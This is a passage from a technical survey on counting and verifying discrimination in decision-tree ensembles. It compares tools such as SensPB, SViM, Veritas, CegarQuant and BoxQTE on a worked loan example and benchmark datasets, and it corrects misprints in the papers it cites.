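The construction above needs a small change if the count uses a score gap instead of a decision, because v₄ appears in only one tree and changing it always moves the score by the same amount. The modified version starts every clause's tree with a test of the protected attribute. If the attribute is false, the tree outputs 0. If it is true, the tree outputs 1/m when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. Changing the attribute then moves the score by the fraction of clauses that hold, so a gap threshold just below 1 selects the solutions, again with two cells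 for each. This makes the trees one level deeper.

The proof by Ahmad and colleagues left open whether the existence question is also hard for shallower trees. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, show that it is hard even at depth 1, where each tree makes a single comparison. They start from the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 8. Each integer gets a yes-or-no feature and a tree that adds the integer to the score if the feature is on. One more tree tests the protected attribute and adds −8.5 or −7.5. If the chosen integers add up to S, the score is S − 8.5 or S − 7.5, and these have opposite signs only when S is 8. Two subsets add up to 8, {8} and {3, 5}, so 4 of the 16 inputs are sensitive, counting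 both values of the protected attribute.

Subset-sum is hard only when the integers are large. If the leaf values have few digits, a program can solve the problem quickly by keeping a table of all the totals it can reach. The hardness of the depth-3 construction doesn't depend on large integers, because its leaves take only two values. Varshney and colleagues also find that at depth 1, polynomial time is enough if the number of unprotected features stays below a fixed limit, however many features are protected.

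The number of trees also has to grow. With a fixed number k of trees and at most L leaves in each, there are at most Lᵏ combinations to check, which is polynomial in L. (Ahmad and colleagues remark that the problem stays NP-hard when the number of trees is fixed and only the depth varies. For trees written out in full, that looks like a slip.)

All of these results concern the worst case. Developers train their models on data rather than building them from logic problems, and a general-purpose solver can often handle the trained models.

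### SensPB: a search with weighted bits

Ahmad and colleagues built a tool called SensPB, which translates the question into pseudo-Boolean constraints. A constraint of this kind compares a weighted sum of true-or-false variables, counted as 1 or 0, with a fixed number. The format suits tree ensembles because it can express both the logic of the paths and the final addition of leaf values. The encoding describes two inputs at once:

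1. For each of the two inputs, create one bit per threshold and add the ordering rule.
2. Require the two inputs to have the same bits for every unprotected feature.
3. For each input, create one bit per tree node, which is true if the input passes through that node. Every root's bit is true. If a node's bit is true, the result of its comparison determines which child's bit is true.
4. Require each input to reach exactly one leaf in every tree. This already follows from the other rules, but stating it can help the solver.
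5. Require the first input's leaf values to add up to at least δ and the second's to at most −δ, where δ is the raw score that corresponds to the chosen confidence margin p.

The loan model needs 40 bits: 5 for thresholds and 15 for tree nodes, for each of the two inputs.

The encoding needs integers, but leaf values are real numbers, so SensPB multiplies each value by a precision factor α and rounds it in the direction that makes a pair easier to find. For the first input it rounds leaf values up and the required total down, and for the second it does the reverse. Rounding can therefore create false pairs but never hide real ones, so if the solver finds no solution, the model is not (p, F)-sensitive. If it finds one, the true scores can miss the required values by at most (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees.

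The loan model shows the effect at p = 0.1, where δ is 0.405 and the model isn't sensitive. With α = 10, however, SensPB would accept a false pair. For a 60-year-old with an income of 400 and race code 3, the leaf values −0.02, 1.62 and −1.30 become 0, 17 and −13. They add up to 4, and the required total of 4.05 also becomes 4. With α = 30, the leaf values become 0, 49 and −39, which add up to 10, short of the required 12. No other pair passes either, so the solver would prove that the model isn't sensitive at this margin.

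In their experiments, Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees, which limits the error to slightly more than 0.1. They used p = 0.15, which requires a score of 0.62 in each direction. The error is too small to change a decision at that score, so every pair they found had opposite decisions, though the confidence could be slightly below the stated level. They treated one feature at a time as protected and allowed an hour for each. For comparison, they also implemented an earlier encoding and ran both on Z3, an SMT solver (a program that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic), so the difference in speed comes from the encoding.

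| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB, average | SensPB, slowest feature | SMT encoding, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 23 s | 57.2 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 12.9 s | 106 s |
| Handwritten digits (two classes) | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | 15.3 s | time-out |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 16.5 s | 124.5 s | time-out |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 331 s | time-out | time-out |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | time-out | time-out |

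Depth seems to matter more than the number of trees. Checks on the synthetic model, which has 200 trees of depth 6, took 16.5 seconds on average, while checks on some features of the IJCNN model, which has only 60 trees but a depth of 8, ran out of time. Most of these datasets aren't about people (the Higgs data come from particle physics), so the results indicate how fast the checks run, not how fair typical lending models are.

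The confidence margin also affects the running time. On the IJCNN model, SensPB took about 16 seconds at p = 0.15 but 1,100 seconds at p = 0.4. This is likely because very confident pairs are rare, so the solver must rule out much more of the input space before it finds one or proves that none exists. Raising the precision factor from 100 to a million made little difference, with times between 16 and 22 seconds.

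### A mixed-integer encoding

Varshney and colleagues instead use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which consist of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value in a range. They build on an older encoding of tree ensembles, which has a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold test and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1. If a node's test variable is 1, the variables for leaves on its "no" side must be 0, and if it is 0, those on its "yes" side must be 0. As in SensPB, there are two copies of this encoding, and they share the variables for tests on unprotected attributes.

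This older encoding was slower on average than SensPB when used directly. Varshney and colleagues sped it up with additions that use the fact that many leaves have no protected attribute on their path. If the first input reaches such a leaf, the second must reach it too. The loan model has four of these unaffected leaves: the two in tree 2 for incomes of 600 or more and both leaves of tree 3. Their values cancel in the difference between the two scores, so the remaining five leaves must account for the whole difference of at least 2δ.

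This gives the solver a much shorter inequality, which can rule out pairs early. In the loan model, changing race can move the output of tree 1 by at most 0.87 and that of tree 2 by at most 0.92. The scores of a pair can therefore differ by at most 1.79, which excludes every δ above 0.895 before the solver accounts for how the trees interact. Varshney and colleagues prove that the additional constraints never remove a valid pair. They also set the solver's objective to maximise the difference between the scores, which helps it find pairs that meet the requirement.

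Their tool, SViM, can also favour pairs close to real data, but the speed tests didn't use this option. The tests covered 1,290 combinations of model, protected feature and required gap, with 4 to 800 trees per model and a time limit of one hour per combination. On the 1,103 that took at least a second, SViM was on average about 8 times faster than the older mixed-integer encoding and 5 times faster than SensPB. SViM never ran out of time, while SensPB did 205 times and the older encoding 153 times. The older encoding therefore finished more of the hard cases than SensPB, despite being slower on average. SViM also uses a different solver from SensPB, the commercial program Gurobi instead of Z3, and Varshney and colleagues don't separate the effect of the solver from that of the method.

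The gaps in these tests were 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These are presumably raw scores, since they can't be the probability margins in the paper's definition, where a margin of 0.5 would already require certainty. If so, the required confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

SViM also handles models with more than two classes, which SensPB doesn't. On these models it was about 15 times faster than the older encoding, which timed out on 256 of 538 combinations. Protecting up to five features at once made the search faster. Varshney and colleagues explain that this leaves fewer unprotected features for the solver to search over. An auditor who protects race, sex and age together therefore shouldn't expect it to be harder to determine whether a sensitive pair exists.

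### Searching and listing boxes

Other tools work with the boxes directly. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes Veritas, which builds boxes one leaf at a time and tracks an upper limit on the score each unfinished box could reach. In the loan model, the largest leaf values in the three trees are 0.85, 1.75 and 0.72, so no applicant can score above 3.32. No applicant can reach 3.32, because the 1.75 leaf requires an age of at least 50 and the 0.72 leaf requires an age below 50. As Veritas chooses leaves, it discards those that contradict earlier choices, and the limit falls to 2.45 and then to 2.32. An actual box scores 2.32, so that is the maximum. The search completes only two of the 12 boxes.

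To look for unfair treatment, Veritas builds two boxes in parallel and maximises the difference between their scores, while the user's constraints keep the unprotected features equal. It can stop at any time and report the best pair so far and an upper limit on the difference. If that limit is below 2δ, no (p, F)-sensitive pair exists. A large difference doesn't prove that one exists, because a score can change from 3 to 5 without changing the decision.

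Ahmad and colleagues compared this approach with SensPB. On the diabetes model in the table, Veritas took 198 seconds and SensPB took 5.9. On Cod-RNA, Veritas took 346 seconds and SensPB took 8.3. On the Higgs model, Veritas found no pair within an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Veritas, because it kept searching for the largest difference while SensPB could stop at the first pair that qualified.

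An earlier tool, VoTE, lists every box and checks each one against the required property. Devos and colleagues object that the number of boxes quickly becomes exponentially large. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) calls the set of all possible leaf combinations the OC-space, where OC stands for output configurations. *OC-space*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats many verification tasks as searches through this set, which take time proportional to its size or to the square of its size. It reports that listing the whole set is nevertheless often feasible in practice and can be faster than methods designed for a single task. An auditor can also use a complete list of boxes for counting, by adding up the sizes of their sensitive parts.

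### Describing where no discrimination can occur

When a model has a sensitive pair, an auditor may still want to know which applicants would get the same decision whatever their protected attributes. The method in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) produces short conditions that guarantee this for anyone who meets at least one of them.

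Their method first computes a set of boxes that together contain every sensitive input. They could get these boxes from VoTE by keeping any two that contain a sensitive pair between them, but their implementation uses an analysis from earlier work on attacks against classifiers. Either way, the set may also include inputs that aren't sensitive, so the method may fail to certify an applicant who is safe. It never certifies one who isn't, because the boxes contain every sensitive input.

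The second stage looks for simple descriptions of everything outside these boxes. It begins with conditions on one feature, such as an income of at least 600, and accepts those that exclude every box. It then combines the rejected conditions in pairs, tests the pairs, and continues with longer combinations. It skips stricter versions of accepted conditions because they would add nothing.

Four boxes in the loan model contain sensitive inputs, all for applicants aged 50 or over with incomes below 600. The method would accept two conditions in the first round, "income is at least 600" and "age is below 50". Together they cover all the inputs that aren't sensitive, so later rounds would find nothing new. A lender could use this result, for instance, to send only older applicants with low incomes to a human reviewer.

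If the search runs to the end, its conditions cover everything outside the boxes. An auditor can also stop it early, in which case the conditions are still valid but may leave some safe applicants uncovered. Calzavara and colleagues stopped after six rounds in their main experiments, which used random forests of 5 to 13 trees with sex as the protected attribute. They measured what share of inputs fell inside the boxes, both for real people in held-out test data and for 100,000 random inputs. Their largest models, with 13 trees of depth 6, gave these results:

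| Dataset | Test data inside the boxes | Random inputs inside the boxes | Time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 0.6% | 23.5% | about 30 minutes |
| German (credit) | 37.5% | 48.6% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

The percentages are upper limits on the sensitive share in each set. In most tests, the conditions covered every input outside the boxes after six rounds. The exceptions were all on the German data. On the largest German model, the conditions did not cover 41.5% of the test data, although only 37.5% was inside the boxes. A seventh round eliminated this difference.

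The conditions are short enough to read. The most widely applicable one for the German model covers people with no checking account, savings on record with the bank and no other instalment plans. For them, changing the recorded sex never changes the predicted credit risk. Another covers people without a checking account who request between 250 and about 7,500 Deutschmarks and have one of three credit histories, none of them critical.

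A reader also needs only a few conditions to cover most realistic applicants. Calzavara and colleagues ranked the conditions by how many people in the training data they covered. The top ten covered around 90% of the test data for Adult and Health, and the top twenty covered 80% for German. On random inputs, the top twenty covered only about 30% for Adult and 60% for German, which isn't surprising because the ranking was based on the training data.

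The main limitation is model size. The running time grew exponentially with the number of trees, their depth and the number of rounds, and the largest forests in these experiments had 13 trees of depth 6. SensPB and SViM handle hundreds of trees, but they return only one sensitive pair or a proof that there is none. For a model of realistic size, an auditor may have to accept a partial list of conditions.

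### What one pair leaves open

A proof that no sensitive pair exists is a strong result, but auditors will rarely get one. Calzavara and colleagues cite an earlier study that certified only two of the 40 models it analysed as fair. Similarly, Ahmad and colleagues report that in their experiments with SensPB, every feature they tested in the Cod-RNA, IJCNN and Higgs models was sensitive, even with a confidence margin on both sides. A test that gives the same answer for every feature can't help a developer decide which one to investigate first.

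Two models built with the puzzle construction can differ greatly in how many of their inputs are sensitive, even though a verifier would return one sensitive pair for each. A puzzle with 20 variables and a single solution gives a model with 2 sensitive inputs out of about 2.1 million. A puzzle with 20 variables and only one clause, which seven eighths of all settings satisfy, gives a model with more than 1.8 million.

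The choice of pair also carries little information. A solver such as the one in SensPB stops at any pair that meets the constraints, and a different solver could return a different pair. Maximising the difference in scores, as Veritas does, makes the result well defined, but it finds the most extreme pair, and there may be no others like it.

An auditor could count sensitive cells by running a verifier repeatedly, each time excluding the cells already found. The loan model would need seven runs, six to find the sensitive cells and one to prove there are no more. A model with a billion sensitive cells would need more than a billion runs, and each could take seconds or minutes.

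## Exact counting with upper and lower bounds

Counting becomes practical if each verifier call can settle a whole region, which may hold millions of inputs, instead of a single cell. Researchers first did this for neural networks by cutting the input space into smaller and smaller regions. Zhao and colleagues adapted that method to tree ensembles, then built a faster one, BoxQTE, that uses the boxes the trees already define.

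### Splitting regions until they are fair

DeepGemini, the tool built by Xie and colleagues, joins a neural network to an exact copy of itself. Both copies receive the same unprotected features, but each has its own values for the protected ones. An existing neural-network verifier then looks for an input on which the two copies disagree. DeepGemini starts with the whole input space as its only region and repeats these steps:

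1. Take the region that has waited longest and run the verifier on it.
2. If the verifier proves that the region has no sensitive inputs, add its size to the fair total.
3. Otherwise, cut the region in half along an unprotected feature and put both halves in the queue.

The fair total divided by the size of the input space never exceeds the true fairness score, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid lower bound, although it can be loose. Xie and colleagues ran DeepGemini for 30 minutes on each of several networks trained on COMPAS, with race protected and 50 to 250 hidden neurons. With one of its best splitting rules, the average score for each network size was between 31% and 70%. The rest of the input space could be sensitive, or DeepGemini might not have classified it yet.

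*FairQuant* replaces the verifier with a calculation that needs less computation. For each region, it computes one range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every woman in the region, and another for every man. If both ranges are above zero or both are below, the whole region is fair. If one is above and the other below, every input in the region is sensitive. Otherwise, FairQuant cuts the region along the feature that seems to influence the output most. After 15 cuts, it also tests up to ten random inputs from the region, and if one is sensitive, it stops cutting and leaves the region undecided. After 20 cuts, when a region is about a millionth of the input space, it leaves the region undecided regardless of such tests.

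Because FairQuant can prove that a region is entirely sensitive, it also gives an upper bound on the fair share. On seven COMPAS networks, one of them with 10,000 neurons, it classified the whole input space and found 97.3% to 98.2% of it fair. On the other 25 networks tested, it proved 0% of the space sensitive, so the upper bound stayed at 100%. For one network trained on the Adult census data, FairQuant found 71,012 sensitive inputs but could prove only 19% of the space fair and none of it sensitive, so the true fair share could be almost anything above 19%. Naik and colleagues call the method incomplete for this reason.

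### The same method on trees

Zhao and colleagues call their tree version CegarQuant, after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a general technique that looks more closely each time it finds a counterexample. CegarQuant follows DeepGemini's steps but uses an SMT solver to check whether a region contains a sensitive input. It has no test for regions where every input is sensitive.

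In the loan model, with race protected and no tolerance, an input is sensitive exactly when the age is 50 or more and the income is below 600. Suppose CegarQuant cuts the income range at 500 and the age range at 50. It can then prove that all applicants under 50 are treated fairly, and they make up 49.5% of the input space. For older applicants with incomes above 500, a cut at 750 adds another 12.6%, and a cut at 625 adds 6.3%. The total is now 68.4%, close to the true 69.7%, but further cuts add very little. Halving never puts a cut exactly at 600, so a small region always remains that contains both sensitive and non-sensitive inputs.

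Meanwhile, CegarQuant keeps halving the region for older applicants with incomes below 500. Every input there is sensitive, so every piece fails the test and the splitting can't raise the lower bound.

Zhao and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the cut:

- The random rule halves the region along a randomly chosen unprotected feature.
- The node rule picks a random tree node and cuts at its threshold.
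- The hybrid rule uses thresholds for as long as any lie inside the region, and then switches to random halving.

The node rule solves both problems in the loan model. It cuts at 300, 600 and 50, after which no thresholds are left. Every remaining region is either entirely fair or entirely sensitive, so the lower bound is exact and CegarQuant can stop.

This no longer works with a tolerance. If income and age may each differ by 5, the sensitive inputs extend down to age 45 and up to an income of 605, where the trees have no thresholds. Every region that the node rule can produce then contains some sensitive inputs. A sound test must allow the partner to lie outside the region, so it would reject every such region. CegarQuant would stop with a lower bound of zero, although 66.8% of inputs are fair.

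### How BoxQTE finds pairs of boxes

All inputs in a box get the same score, so BoxQTE needs no heuristic for choosing where to cut. The solver only needs to find pairs of boxes, and ordinary interval arithmetic gives the number of sensitive inputs in each pair.

The formula that Zhao and colleagues give to the solver describes two inputs, x and x′. For each input and each tree, it has one variable for the leaf value and one for the number of the path that the input takes. Its constraints are:

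- If an input lies within the ranges of a path, the tree's leaf value and path number are those of that path.
- The leaf values of x add up to more than logit(κ) or less than −logit(κ), where logit(κ) = ln(κ/(1 − κ)) is the raw score that corresponds to the confidence threshold κ.
- The total for one input is positive and the total for the other is negative.
- Each unprotected feature differs by no more than its tolerance, and at least one protected attribute differs.

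(The general formula in the paper requires the difference to be strictly smaller than the tolerance. No pair could meet that condition at a tolerance of zero. The worked example in the appendix uses "at most", which is clearly what the experiments needed.)

A solution contains two inputs, x and x′, but BoxQTE keeps only their path numbers, which identify two boxes. Three kinds of task run in parallel. The first lists the boxes whose confidence is above κ, adding a constraint after each solution so that the solver can't return the same box again. The second takes each box on that list, fixes the path numbers of x, and lists all the partner boxes that contain a suitable x′. The third lists the boxes whose confidence is at or below κ, which helps narrow the bounds.

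### The sensitive part of a box

Not every input in a box has to have a partner in the other box. Let B be a box that covers the range Bᵢ of feature i, and let B′ be a partner box with ranges from l′ᵢ up to r′ᵢ. Zhao and colleagues compute the sensitive part of B as a product of ranges,

C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

where each Cᵢ follows one of three rules:

- For an unprotected feature, Cᵢ is the overlap of Bᵢ with the partner's range after widening it by the tolerance, from l′ᵢ − εᵢ up to r′ᵢ + εᵢ.
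- For a protected attribute, Cᵢ is normally the whole of Bᵢ.
- If the partner box allows only a single value for every protected attribute, Cᵢ is Bᵢ without that value, because the two inputs must differ.

Take the loan model's refused box for race code 2, with incomes below 600 and ages of 50 or more. Its size is the width of the income range times the number of race codes times the number of ages, 600 × 1 × 51 = 30,600. The whole input space has a size of 1,000 × 5 × 101 = 505,000. With no tolerance, the solver finds two approved partner boxes:

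| Partner box | Score | Sensitive part of the code 2 box | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| codes 0–1, income 300 to below 600, age 50 or more | 0.25 | incomes 300 to below 600 | 15,300 |
| codes 3–4, income below 600, age 50 or more | 0.30 | incomes below 600 | 30,600 |

The two parts overlap, so their sizes add up to 45,900, more than the size of the box. BoxQTE therefore measures their union, which is 30,600. This equals the size of the box, so the whole box is sensitive. The same calculation for the other three sensitive boxes brings the total to 153,000, or 30.3% of the input space.

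The approved box for race codes 0 and 1, incomes below 300 and ages under 50 has no partner without a tolerance. If income and age may differ by up to 5, the refused box for the same codes and incomes but ages of 50 or more becomes a partner. Its widened age range starts at 45, so it overlaps the approved box at ages 45 to 49. Both boxes include two race codes, so an applicant with either code can be paired with someone who has the other. The sensitive part contains 300 × 2 × 5 = 3,000 inputs, a tenth of the approved box. The refused box for code 2 is also a partner and produces the same sensitive part, so the union is still 3,000.

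The third rule matters when two boxes contain only the same single race code. For example, the approved box for code 2 and ages under 50 is within the tolerance of the refused box for code 2 and ages 50 or over, but all inputs in both boxes have the same race code. Removing code 2 from a range that contains only code 2 leaves nothing, so BoxQTE correctly counts no inputs for these two boxes.

As printed, though, this rule fails when an auditor protects several attributes at once. Suppose race and sex are both protected, B covers men of all five race codes, and the partner box covers only women with code 2. The rule removes code 2 from the race range and "female" from the sex range, which leaves men with codes 0, 1, 3 and 4. But a man with code 2 also has a partner in the other box, a woman with code 2, who differs from him only in sex. The rule misses him because it requires partners to differ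 in every protected attribute, although the definition requires a difference in only one. Unless another partner box covers the missing men, the count is too low and the model looks fairer than it is. A correct version would remove only the exact combination of values in the partner box. Zhao and colleagues protect one attribute at a time in their experiments, so this error doesn't affect their results.

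Computing the volume of a union of boxes, known as Klee's measure problem, can also be slow. *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* (2015) gives the best known worst-case time for n boxes in d dimensions as proportional to n^(d/2). For 100 parts and 16 features, that is 100⁸, or 10 quadrillion steps, although many cases are much easier. In BoxQTE, for example, if one part covers the whole box, the others can be ignored.

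An auditor could instead estimate the size of each union. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024) presents a method that is faster for small errors than an earlier algorithm, which takes time proportional to the number of parts divided by the square of the permitted relative error. For 100 parts and an error of 1%, that ratio is only a million. But these algorithms are randomized and sometimes exceed the permitted error, so bounds that rely on them would no longer be certain.

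### Bounds that hold at any moment

BoxQTE may need a long time to get through all the boxes, so it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the fairness measure while it runs. The bounds use four sizes:

- V, the size of the whole input space
- L, the total size of the low-confidence boxes listed so far
- K, the total size of the confident boxes whose partner search is complete
- Q, the total size of the sensitive parts of those completed boxes

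At any moment,

(K − Q) / (V − L) ≤ fairness measure ≤ (V − L − Q) / (V − L)

Zhao and colleagues omit the proof, which is short. Let N be the true number of confident inputs. The low-confidence boxes contain none of these inputs, so N is at most V − L.

The completed boxes contain K − Q fair inputs, and there may be more elsewhere, so the fairness measure is at least (K − Q)/N. Replacing N with the larger V − L can only make this fraction smaller, so (K − Q)/(V − L) is also a lower bound.

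At least Q inputs are sensitive, so the measure is at most 1 − Q/N. Replacing N with V − L cannot make this smaller, which gives the upper bound above, 1 − Q/(V − L).

Subtracting one bound from the other leaves a gap of 1 − K/(V − L). The gap therefore depends only on how much of the space BoxQTE has finished, not on how much of it is sensitive. A fair box raises the lower bound, and a sensitive box reduces the upper one. This is how the bounds for the loan model would change with no tolerance or confidence threshold if BoxQTE took the largest boxes first:

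| Boxes completed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| 6 | 51.9% | 87.9% |
| 9 | 51.9% | 69.7% |
| 12 | 69.7% | 69.7% |

A bank that required a fairness score of 95% could reject this model after four boxes, before the exact score was known. With CegarQuant, the bank would have to wait for the run to finish, because the upper bound stays at 100% until then.

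With a confidence threshold, listing low-confidence boxes also narrows the gap. At a threshold of 0.6, two of the loan model's boxes fall below it and have a total size of 91,800. After the three largest confident boxes, the gap is 64 percentage points. Listing those two low-confidence boxes reduces it to 56 points without any further search for partners. Once BoxQTE has listed all the confident boxes, it can calculate the total size of the low-confidence boxes by subtraction, so it stops the tasks that look for them.

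### Task priority, task decomposition and box blocking

Zhao and colleagues add three techniques to speed up the search. The simplest is task priority, which processes the largest boxes first. In the loan model, processing the four largest boxes reduces the gap to 52 points, while processing the four smallest would leave it at 76. Priority doesn't reduce the total work, so it mainly helps a user who stops early.

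Each time the solver finds a box, BoxQTE adds a constraint that prevents the solver from returning that box again. Too many of these constraints slow the solver down, so BoxQTE uses task decomposition. When a task has more than 100 constraints, BoxQTE divides it into subtasks that search separate parts of the solution space, and gives each subtask only its share of the constraints. It divides a subtask again if that subtask accumulates too many.

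Box blocking skips partner boxes that can't add anything to the union. In the example above, the partner for codes 3 and 4 already covers all of the code 2 box. If the solver finds that partner first, it doesn't need to look for the partner for codes 0 and 1. BoxQTE therefore adds a constraint that x must lie outside the area that earlier partners cover.

The paper's formula for this constraint contains a mistake. It requires some feature i to satisfy

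xᵢ < l′ᵢ − εᵢ **and** xᵢ ≥ r′ᵢ + εᵢ

No number can be both below the start of a range and above its end, so the solver would find no more solutions after the first partner. If that partner were the one for codes 0 and 1, BoxQTE would count only half of the code 2 box as sensitive. The condition makes sense with "or", since a value is outside a range if it is below or above it. Zhao and colleagues describe the constraint as ruling out only redundant checks, so the "and" is probably a misprint.

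The corrected formula has another problem because it includes the protected attributes. With race protected and no tolerance, every input in the code 2 box lies outside the race range of its partners. That alone would satisfy the condition, so the constraint would never block anything. A correct rule would exclude exactly the inputs that BoxQTE has already counted as sensitive.

### BoxQTE against CegarQuant

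For the experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets: Adult, Bank (a Portuguese bank's marketing calls), COMPAS, Credit (German credit risk) and LSAC (law students in the United States). They report that larger models were not significantly more accurate. Both methods used Z3 as the solver, could run up to 17 tasks in parallel and had a limit of 600 seconds.

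The comparison covered 25 settings without a confidence threshold. Ten had one protected attribute each and no tolerance, and ten had the same attributes with a tolerance of 10% of each feature's range. The other five had no protected attribute and measured robustness, which is whether a small change to any feature can alter the decision.

| | BoxQTE | CegarQuant, random | CegarQuant, node | CegarQuant, hybrid |
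|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without tolerance (of 10) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Completed with tolerance (of 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed for robustness (of 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time | 131.1 s | 495.1 s | 227.8 s | 498.9 s |
| Average final gap | 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

BoxQTE completed all 25 settings, but most of its advantage comes from those with a tolerance. Without a tolerance, the node rule is competitive. On the nine such settings that both methods completed, BoxQTE took 449 seconds in total and the node rule took 485. The node rule ran out of time on the remaining one, Credit with sex protected, which BoxQTE completed in 31 seconds. The node rule was faster on Bank (63 seconds against 102) and on COMPAS with either race or sex protected (11 and 5 seconds, against 34 for BoxQTE in each case).

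With a tolerance, the node rule often failed as it would on the loan model. On Adult with age protected, it stopped after 193 seconds because it had no thresholds left to cut at. The final gap was 1.00, so it had proved almost nothing fair. Early stops like this also make its average time misleadingly short.

The gaps for CegarQuant partly reflect its missing upper bound. On Bank without a tolerance, the hybrid rule ended with a gap of 0.08. If its upper bound was still 1, its lower bound was about 0.92, close to BoxQTE's exact value of 0.9183. The hybrid rule therefore seems to have found essentially all the fair inputs, then spent its remaining time splitting regions that were entirely sensitive. The random rule left a much larger gap of 0.64 on the same model.

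### The measured shares

These are the exact fairness measures without a tolerance or a confidence threshold:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Fairness measure | Sensitive share | BoxQTE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | age | 0.9183 | 8.17% | 101.9 s |
| COMPAS | race | 0.9715 | 2.85% | 34.0 s |
| Credit | sex | 0.9781 | 2.19% | 31.2 s |
| COMPAS | sex | 0.9854 | 1.46% | 33.5 s |
| Adult | age | 0.9964 | 0.36% | 26.4 s |
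| LSAC | race | 0.9991 | 0.09% | 226.3 s |
| Credit | age | 0.9996 | 0.04% | 27.0 s |
| Adult | race | 1.0000 | 0% | under 0.1 s |
| Adult | sex | 1.0000 | 0% | under 0.1 s |
| LSAC | sex | 1.0000 | 0% | under 0.1 s |

(The table of measures in the paper labels the race rows for COMPAS and LSAC as "age". Their running times match those for race in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't list age as a protected attribute for either dataset.)

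The sensitive share varies by a factor of about 200 across the first seven rows of the table. The COMPAS result for race is close to the 97.3% to 98.2% that FairQuant found for neural networks on the same data. The two experiments may have used different codes and ranges for the features, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

For the three measures of 1.0000, the running times suggest that the trees never split on the protected attribute. On Adult, BoxQTE needed 26 seconds when age was protected but less than a tenth of a second for race or sex. With a tolerance, it took 89.7 seconds for both race and sex, and 89.4 seconds for robustness, where there is no protected attribute. Such similar times would be expected if race and sex had no effect on the score. If so, the 1.0000 shows only that training produced trees that do not use these attributes when the other features are available,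 and some of those features may be proxies for them.

### What the speed-ups contribute, and how the method scales

Zhao and colleagues tested the three techniques by switching them off one at a time on 15 settings, with a tolerance of 10% and a confidence threshold of 0.7. The complete version finished all 15 in an average of 129.4 seconds. Without priority, it also finished all 15, in an average of 135.3 seconds. It finished only 12 without box blocking, with an average of 184.4 seconds, and 12 without decomposition, with an average of 211.0 seconds. These last two averages are too low because they count the unfinished runs as about 600 seconds.

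Box blocking and decomposition help on different datasets:

| Setting | Complete BoxQTE | Without box blocking | Without decomposition | Without priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 56.7 s | 203.0 s | 59.9 s | 63.1 s |
| Bank, age | 54.3 s | 53.2 s | 319.3 s | 53.2 s |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 s | 28.6 s | 128.1 s | 28.2 s |
| Credit, age | 18.0 s | 27.4 s | 47.3 s | 18.0 s |
| LSAC, race | 505.3 s | time-out, gap 0.11 | time-out, gap 0.52 | 531.0 s |

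Priority makes a much larger difference to the intermediate bounds. In one run, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after 250 seconds was 0.014 with priority and 0.605 without it. This must have been an LSAC run, since the complete version finished every other dataset in less than a minute. A user who stopped the run with priority halfway would know the fairness measure to within 1.5 percentage points.

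The confidence threshold also saves time, because BoxQTE doesn't need to look for partners of low-confidence boxes. At the same tolerance, adding the threshold cut the run time from 188 seconds to 54 in the Bank setting and from 87 to 18 in the Credit setting, but only from 557 to 505 in LSAC.

Running time depends more on how many boxes the trees create than on the number of features. LSAC has 11 features and was the slowest dataset, while Credit has 20 and was among the fastest. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), the paper that introduced VoTE, gives the number of possible path combinations for B trees of depth d as 2^(d·B). For the models in these experiments that is 2¹⁵⁰, a 46-digit number. BoxQTE finished, so the great majority of these combinations must have been contradictory.

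Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required is proportional to the number of box pairs to examine, and that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. They name better scalability as an important direction for future work. Their slowest setting, LSAC with race as the protected attribute and a tolerance, took 557 of the permitted 600 seconds, so a somewhat larger model of the same kind might not have finished. The bounds would still have been valid, but for a much larger model they could stay too far apart to be useful.

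## Approximate counting of cells

BoxQTE's bounds are guaranteed to be correct, but they can stay far apart if a model has too many boxes. Naik and colleagues accept a small risk of error in return for speed. Their tool XCount, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification, estimates the cell count from a random sample of sensitive cells. The user sets a limit on the error and chooses how often the error may exceed that limit.

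### Model counting

XCount builds on research into model counting, which means computing how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. Here "model" means a satisfying assignment, not a trained classifier. For example, three of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula "v₁ or v₂". To use a general-purpose counter on a classifier, a researcher writes a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond to the inputs of interest.

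Such a formula usually contains auxiliary variables, for instance to record which path an input takes through a tree. One input can then appear in several solutions, which would make a plain count too high. A projected counter instead counts only the distinct settings of chosen variables. To count sensitive cells, the researcher chooses the bits of one input and leaves out those of its partner, so that a cell with ten partners counts once.

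Exact counting is #P-hard here too, so many tools estimate the number instead. Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty (2021), in *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model*, give a standard definition of a good estimate. A random estimate Z is an (ε, δ)-approximation of the true value Y if

Pr[ |Z − Y| ≤ ε|Y| ] ≥ 1 − δ

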